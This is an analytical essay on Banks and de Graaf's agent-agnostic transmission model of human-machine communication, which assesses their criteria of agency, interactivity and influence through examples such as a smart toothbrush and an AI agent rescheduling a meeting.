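# Banks and de Graaf's agent-agnostic transmission model of communication

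## The transmission model and the usual division of roles

The agent-agnostic transmission model is a proposal in communication theory that no communicative role, such as sender, channel or receiver, belongs by nature to humans or to machines. An agent here is any actor, human or machine, that causes or initiates an event. In *Toward an Agent-Agnostic Transmission Model*, Banks and de Graaf (2020) argue that researchers should assign each role by looking at what an agent does, and they offer agency, interactivity and influence as first criteria. Jaime Banks, then at Texas Tech University, studies people's relations with social robots and videogame characters, and Maartje de Graaf, at Utrecht University, studies how people respond to robots. Their paper is theoretical and appeared in the inaugural volume of the journal *Human-Machine Communication*.

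### Shannon's diagram

Banks and de Graaf reinterpret a model that comes from engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) divided any communication system into five parts and added a source of noise.

Suppose a woman wants to telegraph her brother that she will arrive on Tuesday. She is the information source, and her message is a string of letters. A transmitter turns the message into a signal that suits the channel. Here the transmitter is an operator with a key, who turns the letters into dots, dashes and spaces, and the channel is the wire. Noise is anything that alters the signal on its way, such as a stray pulse that makes one letter look like another. At the far end, a receiver reverses the transmitter's work and recovers the letters. The brother, who reads them, is the destination.

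Later communication scholars usually call Shannon's transmitter an encoder and his receiver a decoder. They use "receiver" for the party the message is meant to reach, which Shannon called the destination. Banks and de Graaf follow this later usage.

Shannon wanted to know how much a channel can carry and how accurately. He therefore measured information by the number of messages that the source could have chosen. If all the choices are equally likely, the amount is the logarithm of that number, so a choice among 16 messages amounts to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. For a channel without noise he defined capacity as

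C = lim (T → ∞) log N(T) / T,

where N(T) is the number of different signals of duration T that the system allows. A teletype machine with 32 symbols of equal length, free to send them in any order, carries five bits per symbol, and at n symbols a second its capacity is 5n bits a second. The likelihood of each symbol matters too. Telegraph codes save time because they give the commonest English letter, E, the shortest signal, a single dot.

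These quantities do not depend on whether a person or a device chose the message. Shannon described the destination as the "person (or thing)" for whom the message is meant. He could leave open whether the destination was a person because he had set meaning aside at the start, as "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

The mathematician Warren Weaver, who explained the theory to a wider public, made the same point in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949). He imagined a source that can send only two messages, the whole King James Bible or the word "Yes". The situation involves one bit, whichever message is sent. Weaver compared the theory to a telegraph clerk who accepts every telegram and pays no attention to whether it is sad, joyous or embarrassing.

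Weaver thought the diagram could serve for more than engineering. He distinguished the technical problem of sending symbols accurately, the semantic problem of conveying the intended meaning, and the problem of whether that meaning affects the recipient's conduct as the sender wished. For the semantic problem, he suggested adding a "semantic receiver" box to decode the message a second time to fit its audience. He expected such additions to be minor.

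Banks and de Graaf keep the diagram, drop the mathematics and restore meaning to the model. They understand encoding as the translation of meaning, and they define meaning-making as a system's response to a signal from which it extracts information and to which it assigns value. In the telegram case, Shannon's problem is solved once the right letters reach the brother. Banks and de Graaf are also interested in how he responds to them, for instance by keeping Tuesday free. By their definition, a scheduling program that read the telegram and gave the visit priority over other appointments would arguably make meaning too.

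Shannon's theory is neutral between humans and machines because it does not deal with meaning, and a model that reintroduces meaning may not be neutral in the same way. Banks and de Graaf therefore need a separate argument that machines make meaning in a sense relevant to communication. Their broad definition provides much of that argument, but the diagram alone will not convince a reader who thinks that meaning requires understanding or experience.

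### Machines as communicators

Banks and de Graaf make their case within the field of human-machine communication (HMC), which they define, following the communication scholar Andrea Guzman, as the "creation of meaning among humans and machines". Guzman edited *Human-Machine Communication* (2018), the book that introduced HMC as a distinct area of communication research.

The formula departs from how communication scholars had mostly defined communication, as something that humans do. When they studied computers, they studied how people reach one another through them. In *Why Human-Machine Communication Matters for the Study of Journalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Simon (2022) describe this older research as treating the human as the communicator and the computer as the mediator. That division fits a phone call to a friend but not a question to a voice assistant, because the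 assistant composes the answer and there may be no other person involved. In HMC, the machine can be a participant in the exchange, and researchers ask what meaning people make *with* it.

Guzman recalls that scholars at first met resistance to the idea of machines as communicators, and credits talking technology with gradually reducing it. Guzman's interest began when Apple released its assistant Siri in 2011. A workshop followed in 2015 and a first dedicated conference in 2016, and by 2020 the field had its journal. Fortunati and Edwards (2020) wrote in the editorial of its first volume, *Opening space for theoretical, methodological, and empirical issues in Human-Machine Communication*, that the field still needed to work out the model of human-machine communication and the roles of those involved. Banks and de Graaf attempt this in their paper.

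The idea was less novel outside communication departments. Guzman (2020) points out in *Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication* that researchers in artificial intelligence had long treated communication as an exchange of information in which either party may be a human or a machine. HMC added the communication scholar's interest in meaning and relationships. It did not claim that talking to a machine is the same as talking to a person, and Lewis and Simon expressly reject that reading. They also note that machines still mostly mediate between humans.

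Accepting the machine as a communicator still leaves one difficulty. The review essay *Communicating through or communicating with* observes that in human-machine communication (HMC) the machine is both the channel and the producer of messages. A voice assistant, for example, composes an answer and also delivers it to the listener. A model can describe this if it assigns roles by function, which lets the assistant hold two, but not if it gives each thing a single role.

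### The anthropocentric and technocentric views

Banks and de Graaf attribute the usual division of roles to a split between disciplines. Scholars who take the anthropocentric view put humans at the centre and interpret the world in terms of human experience and values. In their studies, people send and receive messages, and machines handle the steps in between. On a website that promotes voter literacy, for example, citizens are the senders and receivers, while the platform encodes, carries and decodes their messages.

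Scholars who take the technocentric view start from the technology's features, which enable or constrain what people can do. They describe machines as generating, seeking and processing information. They treat people either as users to whom the system must deliver something or as a component whose mistakes the system must tolerate. Banks and de Graaf cite research on robots designed to tolerate human faults.

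| | Anthropocentric view | Technocentric view |
|---|---|---|
| Roles of humans | Sender and receiver | User or input; at worst, something close to noise |
| Roles of machines | Encoder, channel and decoder | Sender and encoder; receiver and decoder |
| What it explains well | How people communicate through machines, with the behaviour, risks and values involved | How systems generate and handle information, and how their design shapes human action |
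| What it misses | Communication with machines, and machines in roles other than mediation | What the messages mean to those who receive them, and how people experience them |

The anthropocentric column has good support, because scholars of computer-mediated communication wrote these roles into their definitions. Banks and de Graaf quote one from 1993 that describes a computer conferencing system as a means of communication "among human beings". The philosopher David Gunkel (2012) attacked the same assumption before Banks and de Graaf did, calling the computer-mediated framework influential and successful, but no longer tenable.

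The technocentric column is more of a reconstruction. Banks and de Graaf concede that researchers in this tradition often do not use the transmission model formally, so they infer the roles themselves. They also describe the tradition in two ways. In their introduction, they say the technological disciplines treat humans merely as senders or receivers, but on the next page they describe machines as the senders and receivers and humans as close to noise. Both descriptions may fit some studies. For a search engine's designer, a person who types a query is a sender, and a person who mistypes it is a source of noise. But if both fit, the literature seems less neatly opposed to the anthropocentric view than the column suggests.

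Neither division comes from the original model. When Weaver applied the diagram to speech, the brain was the source, the voice the transmitter, and the listener's ear and auditory nerve the receiver, so human bodies did the encoding and decoding. Weaver also allowed a definition of communication broad enough to cover equipment that tracks an aeroplane and thereby affects a guided missile, with machines at both ends. This precedent supports Banks and de Graaf's proposal more than they acknowledge. The reframing they propose largely restores the freedom the model had in the 1940s as to who may fill which role.

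### The objection that the model runs one way

Many communication scholars would rather drop the model than reframe it. Banks and de Graaf acknowledge the complaint that it is rigid and linear, citing a 2000 paper by the information scholar Ronald Day.

Frijns, Schürer and Koeszegi (2021) set out the complaint more fully in *Communication Models in Human–Robot Interaction*. In a transmission model, a message carries its meaning from a source to a receiver, and the model leaves out feedback and the context in which the parties meet. Drawing on the communication theorist Lawrence Kincaid, they add that a one-way model implies that the sender affects the receiver but the receiver does not affect the sender. They accept that the model suits its original purpose, the technical transfer of signals, but deny that it can show how people arrive at shared meaning.

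Transactional models answer this complaint by making each party both a sender and a receiver. In the best-known version, by Dean Barnlund, people construct meaning from each other's behaviour and from their surroundings rather than unpacking a meaning that someone else has put into a message. The process is continuous and circular, and no exchange ever repeats exactly. *Rethinking Communication*, a chapter in a university textbook, contrasts it with a tennis match, where each player waits for the ball. A listener who frowns halfway through a sentence has already sent a message, and the speaker may change the end of the sentence in response. The sister cannot adjust her telegram this way, because she cannot see her brother's face and any answer he sends is a new telegram.

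Banks and de Graaf reply that the model is worth keeping as a "parsimonious starting point". It describes the core functions of communication, which do not depend on the type of agent that performs them. They think a field needs this independence to bring together research on humans and research on technology. They leave the extension to transactional and other more complex models for future work.

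The reply is a sound defence of the model for their immediate purpose. They ask whether a machine can be a sender or a human a channel, and one can ask that about a single transmission without knowing what came back. The sparse diagram also has an advantage over Barnlund's richer model. Shannon's "person (or thing)" needs no change to include a machine, whereas Barnlund's central definition would have to be rewritten because it describes communication as acts in which meaning develops within human beings.

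The model's one-way flow is also fairly easy to fix. Banks and de Graaf include feedback in their example of an internet-connected toothbrush whose application reports back to its user, although feedback is not among Shannon's five parts. Robotics researchers Thomas Hellström and Suna Bensch go further. Their model, as Frijns and colleagues describe it, joins two of Shannon's chains into a loop between human and robot and adds a factor for context. A two-way chain allows mutual influence, although it still proceeds by turns, which suits a typed exchange with a chatbot better than a conversation between two people who talk over each other.

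The reply does not answer the complaint about meaning. In the transmission model, the message exists before anyone sends it, and communication succeeds if the message arrives intact. Banks and de Graaf, however, adopt a definition of HMC as the *creation* of meaning among humans and machines, which they call a joint activity. If the parties create meaning together, it was not all present at the source, and adding a second arrow back to the source does not change that. Independence of agent type does not settle the matter either, because a transactional model could also have it if its definition were suitably amended. Their argument therefore supports the transmission model only as a starting point. It gives researchers a workable list of roles and a reason to keep an open mind about who fills them, but it does not explain how a person and a machine come to mean something together.

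## The case for assigning roles by function

Banks and de Graaf argue that three changes in how people and machines communicate have undermined the usual division of roles. They do not set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. *Operational shift.* Machines now do things in communication that scholars reserved for humans, and humans do things that scholars reserved for machines.
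2. *Phenomenological shift.* People experience machines as partly humanlike and humans as partly machinelike.
3. *Ontological shift.* The categories "human" and "machine" are converging, and the line between them is less firm than it was.
4. *Conclusion.* Researchers should therefore treat both humans and machines as candidates for every communicative role, and should settle who holds a role by function, meaning what each agent actually does in the exchange.

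The premises describe how things are, but the conclusion is advice on method, so something must link them. Banks and de Graaf use the phrase "basic capabilities" as the link, taking it from a 1979 lecture on equality by the economist Amartya Sen. If humans and machines both have enough capability to perform a function, they deserve equal consideration for the role that goes with it. The premises therefore support the conclusion only to the extent that they show such capabilities.

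### What agents do

A voice assistant such as Siri is a source. A chatbot is a receiver, and users may have to reword their questions before it can process them. Some videogame avatars initiate feedback when they reject or correct a player's request.

Humans take on machine roles too. A witness who memorises a licence plate to repeat it to a police officer is a channel, since the number should reach the officer unchanged. Someone who "likes" a friend's post out of habit encodes a response according to a norm, without composing anything original. A reader who sorts real news from fake on social media is a decoder.

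This premise supports role exchange. One machine that acts as a source is enough to refute the claim that only humans can be sources, just as one human channel refutes the claim that only machines can be channels. The witness is an especially good example because it depends on no new technology. People carried messages for one another long before the telegraph, so "shift" is partly the wrong word for the human side, and most of the change has been in what machines can do.

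Some of the evidence that Banks and de Graaf list for assigning roles by function belongs elsewhere, because it concerns how people perceive machines. They note that people respond to talking machines much as they respond to people, and may perceive a social robot as producing messages intentionally. Siri is a source because it produces the answer, regardless of how its users perceive it.

### How agents seem and what they are

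The phenomenological premise concerns how people perceive machines and each other. Machines give off social cues, such as a voice that offers help, an avatar that follows its player around, or a chatbot's pause before it replies. People respond to these cues socially and sometimes form relationships with the machine. They also describe people in mechanical terms, saying that someone "processes" bad news or feels like a cog in the system.

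How people interpret a machine's output doesn't show what the machine does. A user may take a chatbot's pause for thought when the cause is a slow connection. But interpretation is part of communication, so if people treat a machine's output as something said to them, a researcher who models the machine only as a channel will misjudge how they respond. That is a good reason to study machines as *apparent* sources, but whether they are actual sources depends on evidence of how they operate.

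For the ontological premise, Banks and de Graaf define a human as an entity with the personhood of a unified, conscious member of *Homo sapiens*, and a machine as an assembly of parts that pass force, motion and energy to one another in a predetermined way. They count information as energy. They also describe cases that make this distinction harder to maintain. Twitter bots once only reposted other people's messages, but later bots filled in profiles, imitated human posting rhythms and looked for followers. Biohybrid robots contain cultured muscle tissue that moves a joint when a current stimulates it. Some people have mechanical limbs, and researchers can model and predict a good deal of human behaviour computationally.

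Some agents, such as a robot with a strip of living muscle, are hard to classify as human or machine, but that does not make humans and machines equivalent. Banks and de Graaf's own definitions also distinguish the two, since they mention consciousness and moral qualities only for humans. The hard cases do support assigning roles by function. Researchers who must classify an agent as human or machine before assigning it a role will get stuck on a social media account that a person and a program run together. They can avoid this by asking what the account does. Some scholars have responded to hard cases by proposing new categories of being, but Banks and de Graaf sensibly prefer to set the categories aside.

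The operational premise alone could therefore be enough to support the conclusion, at least for roles that only require producing, carrying or processing a message.

### Meaning-making without understanding

Banks and de Graaf want machines to count as makers of meaning as well. Their definition is based on extracting information and assigning value, and it allows a system's response to be behavioural, computational or of some other kind. It draws on *A theory of meaning* (2006), in which Neuman describes meaning-making as a procedure for extracting the information a message conveys, and information as the values one may assign to an indeterminate signal. Neuman presented meaning as a key concept for understanding living systems, while Banks and de Graaf apply the definition to machines.

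"Value" is ambiguous here. It can mean the value of a variable, which fits Neuman's phrasing, as when a clerk decides whether a smudged letter is an E or an F. It can also mean importance. Even a thermostat arguably qualifies under both senses, because it registers 17 degrees, classes that as too cold and switches on the heating.

Banks and de Graaf add that agents make meaning according to their own natures, so machine-made meaning may be "different from but not lesser than" human meaning. They also allow that the two may not differ at all, since natural and artificial intelligence may both draw on scripts, routines and maps. One of their examples is a self-driving car choosing between the quickest route and the most scenic one.

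Biology offers some support for the idea that meaning can exist in forms unlike ours. *The Nature of Meaning. Meaningful Information* describes a paramecium, a single-celled organism, that moves away from acid water. For the paramecium, the acid means that its surroundings are becoming hostile, although it has no inner language to express this. The example supports attributing meaning to cells more than to thermostats, because the paramecium's own survival is at stake, whereas the temperature matters to the householder rather than to the thermostat.

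Critics can object that the definition leaves out understanding and intention. On a familiar view, a speaker means something by an utterance and a listener grasps that meaning. According to the website Information Philosopher, the philosopher Paul Grice insisted that the meaning comes from the speaker's intentions.

Kopp and Krämer (2021) make a psychological version of the objection in *Revisiting Human-Agent Communication*. They argue that people not only decode each other's messages but also estimate what the other person believes, wants and feels, which psychologists call mentalizing, and test and correct the estimate as the conversation goes on. In their example, an 18-month-old excitedly tells her grandfather that her father has just put up the Christmas tree. By Banks and de Graaf's definition, the grandfather makes meaning if he extracts the news about the tree and gives it some value,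 even if he does not notice that the child spoke because she wanted to share her excitement. Kopp and Krämer also judged that no conversational system of 2021 could hold a half-decent conversation. That judgment is out of date, but their account of human communication does not depend on it.

Defenders of the broad definition can argue that a strict test of intention and understanding would exclude much human communication, including the habitual "like" and perhaps the witness's recital of a number. They can also note that scholars of signs disagree about whether intention is necessary. According to Frijns and colleagues, the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure tied signs to intentional use, while the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce did not require a sign to be part of intentional communication.

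That makes the definition respectable, but it does not establish that machine-made meaning is "not lesser". The thermostat and the grandfather both meet a minimal standard, which does not make them equal beyond it. The phrase is reasonable as advice not to rank the two kinds of meaning before studying them. Frijns and colleagues discuss a more cautious vocabulary from the philosopher Johanna Seibt, in which a robot may replicate the process of communicating, or only imitate or approximate it. These terms let a researcher record how much of the process is present.

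### Dennett's stances and the word "function"

Banks and de Graaf recommend studying what agents do from a viewpoint similar to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "physical stance." In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies a person might use to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer.

- From the **physical stance**, one predicts from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle one could trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits to the printed reply, though Dennett calls this a "pointless and herculean labor". People mostly use the stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will not answer because it is unplugged.
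- From the **design stance**, one predicts from knowledge of the program and assumes that every part does its job. The same stance yields the prediction that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin.
- From the **intentional stance**, one credits the computer with information and goals, and works out which move would be most rational.

Dennett regards the choice among the intentional, design and physical stances as practical. The same person may take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it.

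Banks and de Graaf choose the physical stance because they distrust assumptions about what a machine is meant to do (the design stance) and what it may be said to intend (the intentional stance). Such assumptions can hide part of an exchange. A buyer who thinks of a smart speaker as a music player may never consider that it sends voice commands to a company's servers, which are also receivers.

Banks and de Graaf cite the philosopher Stephen Stich's critique of Dennett on how complex a physical account would be. The critique also shows that people who take the intentional stance can miss differences in internal processes. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) retells Dennett's story of two robots that act like a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally produces the same behaviour by a different computational strategy. Nobody can tell the three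 apart from the intentional stance. Banks and de Graaf want researchers to attend to functions that may not be directly observable, so they have reason to examine internal processes.

Dennett, however, links function to the *design* stance and calls it "purpose-relative or teleological", whereas the physical stance deals with states and causes. Banks and de Graaf therefore seem to ask researchers to identify functions from a stance that doesn't include them.

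The obvious repair is to read "function" as actual causal role. In this sense, a heart's thumping has a function in diagnosis because it helps a doctor detect a faulty valve, whatever the heart's purpose is. This reading fits the text, since Banks and de Graaf contrast a machine's actual or potential behaviour with its "human-intended purposes". Dennett also leaves some room for it when he mentions functions "intended or observed".

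Assigning roles by function removes the conflict over purpose but leaves a problem about levels of description. A complete physical account of a smart speaker would list voltages and vibrations without mentioning a message. To identify some of those vibrations as a message, a researcher has to describe the parts more abstractly, by what they do for one another. In practice, Banks and de Graaf therefore need something like a design stance without the designer's purposes.

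Banks and de Graaf would also have to apply the causal reading consistently. At one point they describe the receiver as a "target", which means someone the sender intends to reach. An eavesdropper decodes a message without being its target, but is still a receiver if roles follow from what agents do.

### The toothbrush, told twice

Banks and de Graaf illustrate their method with a smart toothbrush, asking how connected devices might affect people's ideas of themselves. In the conventional account, the user is the source and the toothbrush is the channel. The user's brush strokes become data, which an application receives and adds up before giving the user feedback.

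Banks and de Graaf then start again with the toothbrush as the source. It sends information generated during use to its software, the receiver, which responds with a reminder beep. The beep can also be a new message, which the software sends through the toothbrush to the user.

| | The user brushes | The device reports to its software | The user hears the beep |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Source | No role | Receiver |
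| Toothbrush | Channel | Source | Channel |
| Software or application | Receiver | Receiver | Sender |
| Message | Data on brush strokes | Information generated during use | The beep |

All three columns could describe the same two minutes in the same bathroom. The toothbrush is a channel in the first, a source in the second, and a channel again in the third because the researcher has picked out a different stretch of the process each time. A role is therefore a relation between an agent and an exchange, so calling the toothbrush "a source" without naming the exchange says very little.

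Once a researcher has decided where the exchange begins and ends, the facts limit which roles each agent can have. Nobody could sensibly call the user the sender of the beep, for example. But the model does not specify where the exchange begins, so the researcher has to choose. A dentist who wants to know whether reminders change habits will study the beep, while a privacy lawyer will follow the data to the manufacturer. The researcher also chooses how finely to divide the agents. The middle column separates the toothbrush from software that is part of it, and Banks and de Graaf mention motors, routers and packets of information as further candidates.

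In the conventional account, the user counts as the source even though she is only cleaning her teeth and may not intend to tell anyone anything. If senders had to have intentions, both she and the toothbrush might fail to qualify. Banks and de Graaf treat the two alike, but the drawback is that calling something a "sender" then implies little about its mind or standing.

Assigning roles by function lets Banks and de Graaf examine what they call the "missing mass" of human-machine communication, a phrase they borrow from the sociologist Bruno Latour. They mean the ways machines resist and shape an exchange, and the ways humans follow scripts or merely pass things along. The conventional account treats the beep as the end of a process the user began. An account that starts from the software treats it as a message that may change how she thinks of herself, for instance as someone who neglects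 her teeth.

### The case for an asymmetric model

Frijns and colleagues object to what they call symmetric models, which use the same components for any agent and presuppose that humans and robots function in similar ways. They do not discuss Banks and de Graaf.

Frijns and colleagues hold that humans and robots differ too much in body, cognition and social capacity for this, and that people who overlook the differences will form false expectations. The humanoid robot Pepper, for example, has microphones on top of its head and loudspeakers where its ears should be, so a person who leans in to speak into its ear is speaking into a loudspeaker. They expect the asymmetry to last even if robots improve greatly, so their case does not depend on the limits of robots in 2021.

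Their alternative is AMODAL-HRI, an "asymmetric model of alterity", or otherness, in human-robot interaction. In the human, perception, interpretation and action influence one another, and new beliefs enter a short-term memory that also draws on long-term experience. In the robot, information flows mostly one way, from sensors to the extraction of relevant features, then to a store of knowledge and a choice of action. The model also includes outside parties such as companies, which can reprogram any part of a robot directly but can influence a person's beliefs only through what that person perceives and interprets.

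Frijns and colleagues apply the model to a small lesson in which a person points at a cup and says "cup". The robot recognises the word, links it to the object, stores the pair, and looks first at the cup and then at the person's face. The robot and the person now use the same label, but the person cannot tell whether the robot has learned it. The designers should therefore make the robot confirm the word.

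In the transmission model, the person is the sender, the robot is the receiver, and the word has arrived intact. A researcher could add the robot's confirmation as another message with the roles reversed, but the list of roles doesn't show that the person needs confirmation. To see that, the researcher must know how the two parties differ, and AMODAL-HRI is designed to provide that knowledge.

The objection applies only partly to Banks and de Graaf. They use one set of roles for every agent, but they expect each agent to encode and decode in its own native way, and they deny that agents will "necessarily and equivalently occupy all positions". They ask for equal consideration, and a researcher who considers a robot for the role of receiver can still conclude that it fills the role badly, or in a way no human would.

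The two approaches even depend on each other. Frijns and colleagues kept the two halves of their diagram broadly parallel because nobody could compare them without corresponding parts. A shared list of roles likewise lets a researcher compare how a person and a robot perform as receivers, and so find the asymmetries that matter.

Banks and de Graaf sometimes go beyond equal consideration. They call humans and machines "potentially equivalent" actors, and in their conclusion they extend this potential equivalence to "psychological, social, and moral consequences". The word "potentially" makes the claim hard to refute, but the three shifts do not support it. A machine can take over a person's role as sender without the exchange having the same consequences for the machine as it would for the person.

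## Agency, interactivity and influence as criteria

To consider humans and machines equally for every communicative role, researchers need criteria for judging candidates. Banks and de Graaf propose three "basic capabilities" that both kinds of agent can have: agency, interactivity and influence. They write that an agent with these capabilities "may be adequate" for a role.

That wording suggests a tentative sufficient condition, under which an agent with the capabilities probably qualifies but an agent that lacks one may qualify too. Banks and de Graaf then weaken the claim further, calling the criteria a ground for considering whether an agent may occupy a position. They do not specify what kind or degree of agency, interactivity or influence particular roles require, and they offer the criteria as a starting point for later theory.

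The same three criteria of agency, interactivity and influence apply to every role, so an agent that has them qualifies equally as sender, channel and receiver. They are also capacities, whereas a role depends on what an agent does. For example, a phone in a drawer can carry a call, but it is not a channel until somebody calls it. The criteria may therefore identify agents that could fill a role, but Banks and de Graaf also want them to help with the harder task of determining whether an agent "is acting in a particular communicative capacity".

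### Agency and the speed bump

Banks and de Graaf define agency as the capacity to make a difference through action. They take the idea from Latour and from François Cooren, who studies communication in organisations. Latour's example is a speed bump that makes drivers slow down, and Cooren's is a memo that informs employees of a new policy. Banks and de Graaf intend the definition to counter the tendency to reserve agency for living things, and they add that recognising agency in machines takes nothing away from humans.

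The agency criterion doesn't seem to exclude any agents. A speed bump only lies in the road, so "action" must include being in the way. Banks and de Graaf define agency as the capacity to matter and an agent as something that causes or initiates an event. Anything that causes an event makes a difference, so every agent in their sense has agency. The criterion therefore cannot separate the agents that qualify for a role from those that don't.

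The influence criterion excludes things that could make no difference to an exchange, such as a disconnected telephone in the same room as a call. A researcher can apply it by asking whether anything would have changed without the thing. This is a good way to find overlooked participants, such as the algorithms and network switches that Banks and de Graaf mention. But the criterion isn't enough to determine which role a participant has. In Cooren's example, a memo makes a difference to employees, yet most people would call the memo the message and management the sender.

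Banks and de Graaf say in brackets that agency includes "autonomy and potential intentionality". The speed bump, their leading example, has neither, so it fails the test if agency requires them. If agency doesn't require them, including them in the definition doesn't change the test.

Pickering, Engen and Walland (2017), in *The Interplay between Human and Machine Agency*, define agency more strictly, as the capacity to perform activities in an environment in line with goals that shape how the agent takes part. They apply this definition to machines as well as people, but distinguish the "conscious intentionality" of humans from the "programmed intentionality" of machines that follow their rules. The definition excludes the speed bump and the memo because they perform no activities, but includes a program that books meetings.

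A criterion based on goals would require a researcher to say what a machine's goals are, which is a disadvantage for Banks and de Graaf because they recommended something like Dennett's physical stance to avoid such assumptions. Still, a researcher could infer a program's goals from its behaviour, for example by checking whether it tries another route when the usual one fails. That would preserve most of their neutrality and allow the criterion to exclude some things.

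### Interactivity and the game controller

Banks and de Graaf use "interactivity" to mean a serial exchange of information in which each transmission depends on the one before. The agents must be able to encode and decode signs, which may be physical. In their example, a player presses a button on a videogame controller, which decodes the press as input and may vibrate in return.

Banks and de Graaf draw on *Networked Interactivity* by Rafaeli and Sudweeks (1997), who were interested in what holds online discussion groups together. The paper describes interactive exchanges as carrying a "social, binding force", a phrase Banks and de Graaf keep almost unchanged.

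Sheizaf Rafaeli had worked out the underlying account in 1988. He treated interactivity as a matter of degree and distinguished three levels by how the messages relate to one another:

- In **two-way communication**, messages travel in both directions but need not respond to each other. Two friends who leave each other unrelated voicemails communicate in this way.
- In **reactive communication**, a message responds to the one just before it. A customer asks when a shop closes and the assistant says six.
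- In **interactive communication**, a message responds to a sequence of earlier messages and to how they relate. The customer then asks about Sunday, and the assistant says that it closes two hours earlier, which makes sense only in light of the previous answer.

The fourth message in a reactive exchange depends on the third, but in an interactive exchange it also depends on the first two.

The controller seems reactive by this standard, since it vibrates when the player presses a button. Banks and de Graaf anticipate this objection and call it anthropocentric, on the grounds that it requires a human kind of self-reference that machines may never have. They regard the vibration as a meaningful message native to the machine, comparable to a person shouting "ouch" when pushed.

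The charge has some basis, because the standard comes from human conversation. But Rafaeli's levels concern how messages relate, whoever sends them. The sender must take account of earlier messages but doesn't need a self to refer to. The comparison with "ouch" also works against Banks and de Graaf. A person who shouts when pushed responds only to the push, so Rafaeli's account classifies the shout as reactive too, treating the person and the controller alike, as an agent-agnostic account should.

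The controller might meet the stricter standard if the researcher counts the game as part of it. Suppose a racing game makes the controller shake harder with each crash because the damage to the car accumulates. The vibration then depends on a history of inputs, which the controller alone does not keep. Whether the exchange is interactive therefore depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the machine, as it did with the toothbrush and its software.

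Banks and de Graaf could include machines without relaxing the definition. In *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction*, Sundar, Bellur and colleagues apply Rafaeli's idea to computer systems. They require a system's output to depend on the user's earlier inputs as well as the latest one. A chatbot meets this requirement if, for example, it leaves almonds out of a dessert recipe because the user mentioned a nut allergy several messages earlier. A researcher can test this by removing the allergy remark and seeing whether the recipe changes.

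Such a check is better than asking users, because their impressions can be misleading. Sundar and colleagues built five versions of a film search site and tested them on 110 people. Three versions displayed different amounts of the user's interaction history, and the other two offered a live chat attributed to a machine or to a person. Displaying the history could strengthen the sense that the site's responses depended on what the user had done. Users found the chat more interactive, but it did not appreciably strengthen that sense.

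Even on the looser definition, interactivity is a poor criterion for some roles. A telegraph wire should transmit each signal unaffected by earlier ones. When earlier speech on a telephone line affects what comes later, callers hear an echo, which is a fault. A plain channel therefore needs no interactivity and may work worse with it. Some senders don't need it either, such as a lighthouse, which signals to ships but cannot decode a reply.

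Banks and de Graaf could answer that they never made interactivity necessary. That answer avoids the counterexamples, but it also means that a wire's lack of interactivity is no evidence about whether the wire is a channel. The model would be better if it required interactivity only for roles that involve a continuing exchange, such as conversation partner.

### What influence adds

Influence is the potential to matter to the other party and have effects on it. People influence machines by designing, programming and modifying them, and by supplying the material that machines learn from. To show that machines also influence people, Banks and de Graaf cite experiments in which people became more physiologically aroused when they watched someone torture a robotic toy, and acted spitefully when they felt a computer had betrayed them.

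Banks and de Graaf describe influence as a product of agency and interactivity. Taken literally, this makes influence redundant as a criterion, because any agent that meets the other two will meet it as well. The description also conflicts with their own example of the speed bump, which influences drivers without exchanging messages with them, so influence does not require interactivity.

Agency is the capacity to make some difference. Influence adds a direction, because it is a difference made to a particular other party. This is useful for studying the effects of an exchange, but less so for assigning roles. A woman who writes to her landlord about a leak is the sender of the letter even if the landlord throws it away unread. Influence belongs with what Weaver treated as a separate problem, the message's effect on conduct.

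### An illustration: an AI agent sends an email

To see how far the criteria go, suppose Maya can no longer attend her Thursday meeting with Tom and asks her AI agent to arrange another time. The agent looks at her calendar, writes to Tom from her email address and proposes Monday at two. Tom accepts, and the agent tells Maya. Current agents can ordinarily do all of this.

| Exchange | Sender | Channel | Receiver |
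|---|---|---|---|
| Maya gives the instruction | Maya | The app she types into | The AI agent |
| The email goes to Tom | Maya, the AI agent or both | The mail service, and perhaps the AI agent | Tom |
| Tom accepts | Tom | The mail service, and perhaps the AI agent | The AI agent, Maya or both |
| The AI agent tells Maya | The AI agent, or Tom through it | The app, and perhaps the AI agent | Maya |

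The criteria fit Maya's instruction well. The agent can act on it, the agent's behaviour depends on what she wrote, and the result affects her week. A researcher who thought only people could be receivers would have to explain why nobody received the instruction until Tom opened his email.

The criteria also help to distinguish the agent from the mail service, if the researcher uses Rafaeli's stricter standard of interactivity. Both have agency, since Tom would get no email if either were missing. Both can also influence Tom; the mail service can do so by putting the message in his spam folder. But only the agent is interactive by Rafaeli's standard, because its confirmation depends on Maya's request, its own proposal and Tom's answer, while a mail server that returns an error for a wrong address merely reacts. Under Banks and de Graaf's looser standard, the criteria would no longer separate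 the two, because the server's error message would count as interactive, just like the controller's vibration.

It is harder to say whether the agent is the sender of the email or a channel for Maya. If Maya dictated every word, the agent looks like a channel, carrying her message much as the witness carries a licence plate number to the police. If she told the agent months ago to manage her calendar, and it notices a clash and writes to Tom before she knows about it, it looks like a sender. If she gave only the purpose, as in the example, and left the wording and timing to the agent, it looks like something in between.

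Yet it is the same program in all of these versions, with the same agency, ability to interact and potential to influence Tom. Criteria that consist of capacities therefore cannot explain why its role changes.

Following the psychologist Albert Bandura, Pickering and colleagues use the term "proxy agency" for cases where one agent extends its own agency by using the capabilities of another. Banks and de Graaf take a similar idea from Latour, that one actor may stand in for another who cannot act. Both ideas explain why Maya uses the agent, but they do not determine its role, because a messenger and a negotiator can both be proxies.

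The versions differ in who selects the message. Shannon's measure of information can describe this difference. If Maya leaves the time open and the agent picks one of eight equally likely slots, the agent contributes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she names the slot herself, the agent contributes nothing to that choice. On this approach, the sender is whoever selects the message, and two agents can share the role when each selects part of it.

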